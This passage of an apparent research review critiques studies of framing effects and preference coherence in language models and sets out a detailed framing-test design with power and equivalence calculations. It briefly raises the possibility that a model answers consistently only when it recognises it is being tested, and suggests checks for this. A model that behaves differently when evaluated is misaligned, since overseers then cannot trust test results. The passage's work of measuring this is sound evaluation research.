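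The study does support the claim that reasoning models mostly follow one rule. The correlation between their choices and those of an agent that always takes the option with the higher average was 0.86 or more for the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), but below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. Ge and colleagues compared open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning and found that this training accounts for much of the difference. The leading reasoning models were also nearly unaffected by the order of the options.

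An agent that computes averages correctly will also pass a framing test in which one option has the higher average, because both descriptions give the same averages. So we should expect reasoning models to do well on such a test, though this prediction rests on only three pairs of gambles. It doesn't extend to the Asian disease problem, where the averages are equal and so don't determine a choice. Chandramouli and Gernand cite the study as evidence that reasoning models are insensitive to framing, but it never presented models with two descriptions of the same outcome. For the same reason, it can't show whether the way models read numbers explains their framing gaps.

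### Replacing probabilities with a record of results

Ge and colleagues ran a second comparison that comes closer to keeping the options fixed. Instead of stating the probabilities, some prompts listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random from the same gambles. With these lists, the leading conversational models behaved much less like the agent that maximises average payoff, and the leading reasoning models somewhat less.

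A list of results is a sample, so it may not match the probabilities behind it. Ge and colleagues illustrate a 70% chance of 100 dollars with a list in which 15 of the 20 payoffs are 100 dollars, so a reader would estimate the chance at 75%. The problem is worse in the first of the three pairs, where the options have averages of 33 and 32.64, a difference of 0.36. The average of 20 draws from the 33% gamble has a standard deviation of about 10.5, so a list can easily make the worse option look better. A model that chooses differently after reading the list may be responding sensibly to different evidence.

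### Stating the chance of success or of failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, the October 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, keeps more of the problem fixed. In one of its 240 scenarios, a user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's start-up. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this "will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The equivalence is stronger than in the disease problem because it doesn't depend on a background total such as 600 people. The chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't always add up to 100%.

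Seven models, run at temperature 0, answered every scenario at success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups, or 32.4%. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%.

Only 42 of these changes, or 0.63% of all groups, were direct reversals between "yes" and "no". In 92% of the changes, the model's answer moved one step towards caution from the gain version to the loss version, going from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 groups and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681. This pattern is far too lopsided to be random variation.

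The third answer, "uncertain", makes these results hard to compare with a disease-type test. If the models could only have answered "yes" or "no", some moves from "uncertain" to "no" would have become reversals and others would have disappeared. The scenarios also leave out how much the user could gain or lose, so "uncertain" is often a reasonable answer. An adviser with no settled view could give either recommendation without contradicting its values, but a consistent shift towards caution still shows that the wording influenced the advice.

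Two earlier explanations of framing effects also apply here. If someone reads "a 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of failure" as minimums, the first means a success rate of at least 60% and the second means one of at most 60%. A user who mentions the chance of failure may also be worried about it, and an adviser could reasonably take that worry into account. This kind of leakage is more plausible here than in the disease problem because the speaker has to live with the decision.

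To find out how much of the change was random, Zhang and colleagues took 32 scenarios, rewrote them in a conversational style and gave each version to three models three times. They then tried two remedies. One was an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording. The other put the probabilities into a single standard sentence that gives the chances of both success and failure.

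| Comparison | Recommendation differed |
|---|---|
| Same version, repeated | 7.1% |
| Gain against loss, conversational wording | 34.2% |
| Gain against loss, with the instruction | 22.8% |
| Gain against loss, in the standard form | 6.7% |

The wording clearly matters more than chance, since 34.2% is almost five times the rate for repeats. The standard form turns the gain sentence and the loss sentence into the same sentence, so the models received identical prompts. The 6.7% rate is therefore another measure of how often they give different answers to the same prompt, and the drop isn't evidence that the standard form made them less sensitive to wording.

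In practice, a program could remove this source of inconsistency by rewriting users' probabilities in the standard form before the model sees them, although the advice could still be consistently bad. The instruction is a better test of whether a model can correct itself, because the model still sees two different prompts. It removed about 40% of the disagreement beyond what occurs when the same prompt is repeated.

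### Improving one option step by step

Mazeika and colleagues argued that large models have coherent preferences because one utility function predicts most of their choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether those preferences remain coherent when one of the outcomes gets better or worse.

For *Incoherent Values?*, the research lab MINT had Claude Opus 4.6 turn outcomes from the earlier study into seven-step ladders. The original outcome is step 4, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. After human reviewers revised some of the ladders, GPT-5.5 checked whether each had a clear order, and 100 of 146 passed. In one example from the slides, step 1 is "a faint flicker of contentment" lasting ten minutes, step 4 is "A human is happy for ten minutes", and step 7 is the most intense happiness of a person's life.

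The models first compared the steps within each ladder, and chose the better step 97.3% of the time on average. They then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. Each comparison had 20 trials at temperature 0, ten in each order. This gives a curve of seven percentages for every ladder and alternative, or 3,000 curves for each model. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next, and on average only 59.5% of curves passed.

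The test checks for preference cycles. For example, a model might prefer step 4 to step 3, step 3 to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to step 4. The test doesn't involve description invariance, because the outcomes are supposed to differ.

### How much of this could be noise?

A curve fails if a model chooses the ladder option 20 times out of 20 at one step and 19 times at the next. The rule makes no allowance for chance, and Ajayi and colleagues call it deliberately unforgiving.

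A model that prefers the ladder option at all seven steps but gives the wrong answer at random in 1% of trials has a 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% chance of getting through the 20 trials at any one step without a slip. A slip at step 1 doesn't affect the result if there are none at later steps, but a slip at a later step usually makes the curve fall. Across all possible counts, the curve passes only about 31% of the time. For the pass rate to equal the observed average of 59.5%, the model would have to slip in about 0.44% of trials, or one in 230, which averages to fewer than one slip per curve of 140 answers.

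A coherent but slightly erratic model could therefore produce the headline figure. Noise may not be the cause, however, because real curves aren't all flat and real slips may not be independent. A temperature of 0 should also make slips rarer, but it doesn't eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues used the same setting, and repeated prompts still gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time.

Ajayi and colleagues define a check for noise but report no results from it. The check draws new answers at random from the observed percentages and counts how often the resulting curve passes. It would be too strict. If a curve is at 100% everywhere except one point in the middle, where it is at 95%, the redrawn curve passes 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. That is below their 50% cut-off, so one slip in 140 answers would count as real incoherence.

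The contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% is also smaller than it looks, because the first figure is an average over single answers and the second counts only whole curves that never fall. Within the ladders, models got every comparison right in 817 of 1,500 cases (54%), so by an all-or-nothing standard they did no better on the supposedly easy task.

Other results suggest that most of the falls are small. Ajayi and colleagues fitted each curve with the closest curve that moves in only one direction, and the fit accounted for 93% of the variation on average. They argue that noise would spread the failures evenly over topics, whereas models without reasoning passed 68% of the time on life and species but 38% on personal freedom. But noise is most likely to cause failures where a choice is close, so topics with closer choices would have more of them. Both categories are also small, with four ladders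 for life and species and three for personal freedom.

A flat curve passes the test, so a model can do well by ignoring the differences between the steps. The table compares the pass rate with the share of curves that have a statistically detectable upward trend.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a detectable upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
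| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, reasoning | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest pass rate of all 16 configurations and the lowest share of upward trends. Flat curves can be coherent, for example if an alternative is better than all seven steps. But they make models hard to compare, because a model that responds to every step has more chances to fail. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the pass rate and lowered the share of upward trends. Reasoning may have made these models more coherent, as Ajayi and colleagues conclude, or made their answers more uniform across the steps.

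The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 without chat training, and it isn't comparable with the others. The researchers read this model's probabilities directly instead of counting answers, so a dip too small to show up in 20 trials could count as a failure.

Some falls may also come from differences in how the steps are written. When MINT compared the happiness ladder with saving an alligator, the curve for GLM-4.5 Hybrid fell between steps 3 and 4 and again between steps 6 and 7. Step 4 is the short original sentence, while its neighbours are longer and describe the feeling in detail.

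Even a real fall isn't necessarily irrational if the model has no settled preference between ten minutes of happiness and an alligator's life. As Sher and McKenzie argue, a small improvement to one option doesn't have to settle such a choice. The ladder test is therefore most informative when a fall is large, repeats under a new wording, and involves an alternative that the model otherwise ranks clearly. The 59.5% average doesn't separate such falls from single slips, so it can't be used to estimate how often models are incoherent.

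### Choices that add up to a worse result

Tversky and Kahneman tested coherence without describing anything twice, using a pair of money decisions that McKenzie and colleagues find difficult to reconcile with their position. Most people took a sure gain of 240 dollars over a gamble, but gambled to avoid a sure loss of 750 dollars. The opposite choices would have left them 10 dollars better off either way, so economists say that the opposite combination dominates the one they chose. Anyone who prefers more money to less should reject a dominated combination, whatever their attitude to risk. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another group the combined outcomes, everyone chose the better combination. So people accept the principle but don't notice that it applies when they consider each decision separately.

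The dominated combination takes the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses, which is the pattern that gets the highest score on Ge and colleagues' measure. The risk-averse agent that scored zero avoids this combination. With the same utility function, it takes the sure gain of 240 (−0.887 against −0.902 for the gamble) and the sure loss of 750 (−1.455 against −1.487). It loses 510 dollars for certain, and no other combination is better in every case. So a sign-reversal score can be highest for an agent that chooses a dominated combination and lowest for one that doesn't.

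For this problem to test a language model's consistency, a single prompt has to contain both decisions and state that both will count. If each decision appears in its own conversation, neither prompt indicates that the results will be added together. An agent whose utility function flattens as gains or losses grow could then coherently take the sure gain in one conversation and gamble on the loss in the other, provided that only one decision is real.

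### Leading questions with a right answer

Preferences can tie or be incomplete, but a question of fact has a right answer even when the respondent doesn't know it. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) relied on this difference to build a test from cases in law, medicine and finance and instructions for a simulated robot. In one legal case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts classified this as a question about courts rather than consumer issues.

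The researchers then asked about the same case in many ways. "Is this a courts question?" suggests the right category and "Is this a consumer question?" suggests a wrong one. Each also has a negated form, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", which reverses the right answer from "yes" to "no". Some versions add a detail from the case that points towards one of the categories. The facts of the case are the same in every version, so a model that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once.

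Nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered directly without reasoning. On the yes-or-no questions, none of them got every version of even one case right. This mainly shows that the models were close to guessing, and the wording may be only one of the reasons. Their average accuracy was 52% to 61%, and always answering "yes" would score about 50%. Each case has at least 54 such questions, and even at 61%, a model whose errors were independent would get 54 questions right about once in 400 billion cases.

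The results for Mistral 7B suggest a bias towards "yes". It answered every question correctly in 30.8% of cases when the right answer was "yes", but never when the right answer was "no". Cheung and colleagues found the opposite bias, towards "no", in moral dilemmas, so the direction depends on the model or the type of question.

The multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence because they include a neutral version that suggests no answer. Accuracy was 55% to 62% on the neutral version, 70% to 90% when the question named the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Kim and colleagues also measured how often a model answered every version of a case correctly, with roughly 33 versions per case. The share ranged from 1.4% for Gemma 3 4B to 35.2% for Phi-4, and larger models did better within each family. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 4.8% with 8 billion parameters to 31.1% with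 70 billion. Errors clustered in particular cases, which suggests that the wording affects these models' answers when their knowledge of a case is weak.

Outside a test, someone who asks "Is this a courts question?" probably has some reason to suspect that it is, so a model that is unsure can reasonably treat the suggestion as evidence. In the benchmark, the suggestion isn't evidence, because the researchers suggest right and wrong answers alike. A changed answer here is a factual error, but it doesn't show that the model has conflicting preferences.

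## Conditions for a valid framing test, with a worked design

The disease problem, unlike a question of fact, has no right answer. A researcher therefore has to rule out other explanations before taking a framing gap as evidence of incoherence, or the absence of a gap as evidence of coherence. None of the disease-type tests described so far meets all of the conditions below.

### When a gap is evidence of incoherence

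- Both descriptions must be true of the same outcomes, including what happens to anyone the text leaves out. Otherwise the model may just prefer one outcome to another.
- The researcher needs evidence that the model reads the descriptions as equivalent. Without it, a misreading can pass for an inconsistent preference.
- The options must not be tied, because an indifferent model can answer differently in each frame without contradicting itself.
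- Each option must come first and second, and carry each letter, equally often in both frames. Otherwise an option order effect can look like a framing gap.
- The researcher has to know how often answers differ between repeats of one prompt. Without this baseline, random variation can look like a change of preference.
- The test needs several unfamiliar scenarios, or a memorised answer or a quirk of one text can pass for a general tendency.
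- The researcher must fix the size of gap that matters before seeing the results, to avoid choosing a threshold that suits them.

Another test that Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev shows how badly a single scenario can mislead. Jev had to choose which was more probable: that a person had a certain job, or that the person had that job and also belonged to an activist group. The second can't be more probable than the first. Jev was right in all 500 answers to the well-known version of this problem and wrong in all 500 answers to an edited version. Of 30 further scenarios, Jev answered eleven correctly every time and nine incorrectly every time.

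A test plan needs to specify how to average the scenarios as well as the threshold, because the choice of average can change how many results fall within it. Chandramouli and Gernand planned to pool all versions of their scenarios, which gives the original ones three times the weight of the mirrored ones. On that average, 6 of the 18 results with information cards fell within their 10-point threshold, compared with 2 on the balanced average that they made their main result. They reported both averages, and the balanced one is the better measure.

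### When the absence of a gap is evidence of coherence

- The answers must not be stuck near 0% or 100%, where a change in preference has no room to show.
- The model must not recognise the test, because it may be consistent only when it does.
- The choices must change when the outcomes really change. A model that always takes the sure option has no framing gap, but it would also take a sure option that saved one person.

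Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why the first of these matters. Across all versions of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, the gap between wordings fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 points with four. But in their regression, the loss wording divided the odds of a sure choice by about eight both with no cards and with four. The gap shrank because the model took the sure option nearly every time when there were four cards.

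### A worked design

The following design tests one model. In the first scenario, a landslide has cut off a valley with exactly 600 inhabitants. All of them will die without help, and so will anyone a rescue plan doesn't save. These sentences specify the total and what happens to the people not saved, but not how many people the sure option saves.

The gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The sure option varies in three ways:

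- its frame, which mentions either the people saved or the people who die
- its number, which is 150, 200 or 250 saved (450, 400 or 350 deaths)
- its wording, which gives the number bare, with "exactly" or with "at least"

Mandel tested people with the same three wordings in both frames, and Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment. The "at least" versions show how the model chooses when the text explicitly states a minimum. They don't test framing, because they describe different outcomes in the two frames.

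Eleven more scenarios use other subjects and totals in the same proportions. If 840 people are at risk, for example, the sure option saves 210, 280 or 350. The analysis rescales every number to a total of 600. This doesn't distort the results for a model that maximises expected survivors or has a power utility function, because its choices depend only on proportions.

Each version appears in four arrangements, with the sure option listed first or second and labelled A or B. That makes 2 frames × 3 wordings × 3 numbers × 4 arrangements × 12 scenarios = 864 prompts. The test runs each prompt 11 times at a temperature of 1.0, in a new conversation each time, for a total of 9,504 runs. Each combination of frame, wording and number gets 528 runs.

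The runs should be in random order, so that if the company changes the model partway through, the change affects both frames equally. Imperatrice and colleagues ran their original and edited problems separately, and they note that they can't rule out that the service differed between the two sets of runs.

In separate conversations, the model reads the same scenarios but, instead of making a choice, classifies the number as meaning exactly, at least, at most or roughly that many. The order of these four answers varies. The versions that contain "exactly" or "at least" test whether the model can answer such questions at all. The conversations are separate so that the model's answer can't be a justification for a choice it has just made.

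A less direct question can supplement this one. Mandel describes an experiment by Teigen and Nikolaisen in which people judged which of two forecasters was more accurate when one had overestimated the true amount and the other had underestimated it by the same margin. In the landslide version, one official predicts that 150 people will be saved, another predicts 250, and 200 survive. A model should rate the two officials as equally accurate if it reads the numbers as exact, but should favour the first if it reads them as minimums, since at least 150 people did survive.

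### What each explanation predicts

A framing test should distinguish three explanations of a gap. The model may read the bare numbers as minimums. It may read them as exact but value the outcomes differently in each frame, as in prospect theory. Or it may have a surface bias, meaning that its answers depend on something other than the outcomes, such as an option's position or a memorised response to the words "saved" and "die".

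The bare wording can't distinguish between the first two explanations. Suppose a model chooses only by expected survivors and gives the lower-bound reading a probability of 20%, with every number in the range equally likely under that reading. A sure option that saves *n* people is then worth *n* + 0.1 × (600 − *n*) expected survivors in the gain frame and 0.9*n* in the loss frame. The gamble is worth 200, so the model is indifferent when the sure option saves about 156 people in the gain frame and about 222 in the loss frame.

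Prospect theory gives almost the same numbers. With an exponent of 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, a model is indifferent between the sure option and the gamble when the sure option saves 172 people in the gain frame and 222 in the loss frame. If the sure option saves 200, either kind of model would choose it in the gain frame and choose the gamble in the loss frame.

Adding "exactly" distinguishes the two models. The model that treated the number as uncertain is now indifferent at 200 in both frames, while the prospect-theory model's indifference points remain 172 and 222.

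| | Number reading | Valuation depends on frame | Position or letter bias | Memorised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with bare numbers | Positive | Positive | About zero after balancing | Positive |
| Gap with "exactly" | Zero | Same as bare | About zero | Same as bare |
| Gap with "at least" | At least as large as bare | Larger than bare | About zero | Same as bare |
| Sure choices as the sure option saves more | Rise | Rise | Flat | Flat |
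| Effect of moving the sure option | Small | Small | Large | Small |

Each column describes a pure case, and a real model could combine them. The row on sure choices distinguishes a model that values outcomes differently in each frame from one that has only memorised the usual answers. Both show a gap between frames when the wording includes "exactly", but a purely memorised response should be the same whether the sure option saves 150 people or 250.

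### Dividing the gap

The figures in this table are invented. They give the percentage of runs in which a model takes the sure option in the gain frame and in the loss frame, with the gap in brackets.

| Sure option saves | Bare number | "Exactly" | "At least" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 44 / 10 (34) | 32 / 15 (17) | 94 / 1 (93) |
| 200 | 73 / 27 (46) | 62 / 38 (24) | 98 / 2 (96) |
| 250 | 90 / 56 (34) | 85 / 68 (17) | 99 / 6 (93) |

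At 200, the gap is 46 points with the bare number and 24 with "exactly". Adding "exactly" therefore removes 22 points (95% interval about 14 to 30), which is the part that the number reading could explain, and leaves 24 (95% interval about 18 to 30). Each percentage is based on 528 runs.

This model responds to the outcomes and doesn't always choose the same option. With "exactly" in the gain frame, its share of sure choices rises from 32% to 85% as the number saved rises from 150 to 250. Its very large gap with "at least" shows that it also responds to a stated minimum. If that gap had been no larger than the one with "exactly", the model would probably have been ignoring the words in front of the number, and comparing "exactly" with the bare number would not show how it interprets numbers.

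Tie-breaking can't explain the remaining gap, because the gap appears at all three numbers and a single utility function can make the options tie at no more than one of them.

### Expressing the remainder in lives

A gap in percentage points depends on how decisively a model chooses as well as on how much the frame moves it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the two with the equation described earlier, in which *s* is how loosely answers follow the model's stance. Huang had to estimate the stance from ratings. Here the researcher can replace it with the number of people the sure option saves:

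*P*(sure option) = σ((*n* − *c*)/*s*).

The indifference point *c* is the number of lives saved at which the model takes the sure option half the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted curves of this kind to models' choices between sure gains and lotteries. A framing test needs one curve for each frame, and the difference between the curves' indifference points is the framing effect, measured in lives.

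The calculation involves fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) of a sure choice at each number and finding where the line crosses zero. With "exactly" in the gain frame, shares of 32%, 62% and 85% have log-odds of −0.75, 0.49 and 1.73. The line rises by about 2.5 over 100 lives, so it crosses zero about 20 lives below 200, at 180. In the loss frame, the line crosses zero at 220.

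| Wording | Indifference point, gain frame | Indifference point, loss frame | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | 160 | 240 | 80 lives |
| "Exactly" | 180 | 220 | 40 lives |

When the wording includes "exactly", the model would give up the gamble for 180 certain survivors if the text mentions people saved, but only for 220 if it mentions deaths. This difference of 40 lives is half the shift found without "exactly".

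The same shift of 40 lives can produce very different gaps, depending on how decisive the model is. In this example *s* is 40, and the gap at 200 is 24 points. A more decisive model with *s* = 10 would have a gap of 76 points, and a less decisive one with *s* = 100 would have a gap of 10. A threshold of 10 points corresponds to a shift of 4 lives for the more decisive model and 40 for the less decisive one, so the plan should also set a threshold in lives.

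The method fails when a model is almost perfectly decisive. Suppose the model always switches from the gamble to the sure option at 160 people saved in the gain frame and at 195 in the loss frame. At 150 it takes the gamble in both frames, and at 200 and 250 it takes the sure option in both. The gap between frames is zero at all three numbers, even though the frame shifts the switching point by 35 lives.

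Such models exist. *Sparks of Rationality* found that Qwen3, with thinking turned on, switches sharply at the point where the two options have equal averages. In Huang's study, Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had an *s* of only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its susceptibility could not be determined from the fit. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) treats a related contrast between gains and losses as impossible to identify when a model's choices are at least 98% accurate.

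The researcher can fix this by testing more numbers around the switch. If a model takes the gamble at 150 and the sure option at 200, the researcher tries 175, then the middle of whichever half contains the switch. Four such steps locate the switch to within about 3 lives. The design may also need a wider range of numbers, because prospect theory with its 1992 decision weights predicts indifference in the loss frame at about 287, above every number tested.

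### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test can show that a gap is unlikely to be zero, but a nonsignificant result is not evidence that the gap is zero, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, nearly all of which relied on a nonsignificant result.

An equivalence test can establish that a gap is smaller than some bound, here 10 points in either direction, although no finite test can establish that it is exactly zero. It combines two one-sided tests, one to reject gaps of +10 or more and one to reject gaps of −10 or less. The researcher concludes that the gap is negligible only if both succeed. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10. Chandramouli and Gernand required the whole 95%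 interval to lie in that range, which is stricter.

Whether a gap differs from zero and whether it is negligible are separate questions, so a result can fall into any of four classes. Chandramouli and Gernand's data contain all four:

| Result | Gap and 95% interval | Differs from zero | Within ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, 2 cards | 1.7 (−3.0 to 6.7) | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.1, 4 cards | 4.2 (0.3 to 9.4) | Yes | Yes |
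| GPT-4o, 3 cards | 9.2 (4.1 to 15.7) | Yes | No |
| Students who opened all 4 cards | 6 (−6 to 17) | No | No |

GPT-4.1's gap is probably real but small. The students' result is uninformative because the data are consistent with both no gap and a gap of 15 points.

Lakens recommends choosing the bound from theory or a cost-benefit analysis where possible. Otherwise, researchers can use the smallest effect that their resources allow them to detect. For a framing test, the harm from a wrong choice is a better guide, and stating the bound in lives makes that harm easier to judge.

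### How many runs the test needs

If a model takes the sure option about half the time in both frames, the 95% interval around the gap extends this far on each side, where *n* is the number of runs per frame:

1.96 × √(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*).

This is less than 0.10 only if *n* is at least 193. With *n* = 193, the result falls within ±10 points only when the counts in the two frames match exactly, so a model with no framing gap would pass about 4% of the time.

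Chandramouli and Gernand used 120 runs per frame. By this formula, a model with an observed gap of zero could pass with that many runs only if it chose the sure option more than about 81% of the time or less than about 19%. Both models that passed chose it at least 96% of the time in each frame. The test could therefore find a model consistent only when its rate of choosing the sure option was close to 0% or 100%, where a framing effect is hardest to see.

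A useful test must give a coherent model a good chance of passing. Near a 50% choice rate, a bound of 10 percentage points is 0.2 standard deviations. For that bound and a 90% interval, Lakens gives 429 observations per group for an 80% chance of passing and 542 for a 90% chance. With the stricter 95% interval, the same formula requires 526 for an 80% chance, so the worked design has 528.

It is harder to measure how much adding "exactly" shrinks the framing gap, because this is a difference between two gaps and carries the random error of both. An interval of ±10 percentage points requires about 385 runs for each combination of frame and wording. With 528 runs per combination, the interval is at most ±8.5 points.

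Running each scenario more times can't make up for having too few scenarios. Suppose the gaps in individual scenarios have a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% interval for the average gap over scenarios of this kind is then ±10.5 points with 6 scenarios and ±6.4 with 12, however often the model answers each one. With 6, the interval is too wide to fit within the threshold, whatever the average gap. Huang therefore treats each dilemma, rather than each answer, as the unit when calculating intervals, and *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* likewise resampled whole scenarios.

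### What the design can't settle

The model's stated reading may not be the one behind its choice. Suppose that in 40% of the separate conversations it says the bare number means "at least", and that adding "exactly" to the number halves the gap. These results are consistent, but the model might still have read the bare number as exact when choosing, and responded to the word "exactly" for some other reason, such as being prompted to calculate. A partial check is to put "exactly" somewhere that doesn't affect the options, such as "the decision is due in exactly two hours". If that also shrinks the gap, the model's reading of the number isn't the explanation.

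The remaining gap of 40 lives could have causes other than a difference in how the model values outcomes. Even with "exactly", the gain frame doesn't state the deaths, and the model may respond to the pleasant word without working out how many people die. Another set of prompts could state how many people live and how many die in both frames, though people still showed a small gap when given both. The model may also fail to take "exactly" fully into account, in which case some of the remaining gap still comes from how it interprets the number.

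Someone who accepts incomplete preferences could also defend the model by arguing that its values may not settle the choice when the sure option saves between 180 and 220 people, and that the frame only determines which option it picks within that range. The design can't refute this, but it shows how wide the unsettled range would have to be. A range of 40 lives in 600 is fairly easy to accept, while a range of 300 would mean that the model's values hardly settle when a certain rescue is better than a gamble.

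The design also cannot prove that the model failed to recognise the test. The researcher can search the model's written reasoning for mentions of framing or of Tversky and Kahneman, and can ask it in a separate conversation what the prompt seems to be for. A model that names the disease problem has recognised it, but the absence of any mention is weak evidence that it hasn't, especially when the model answers with a single letter.
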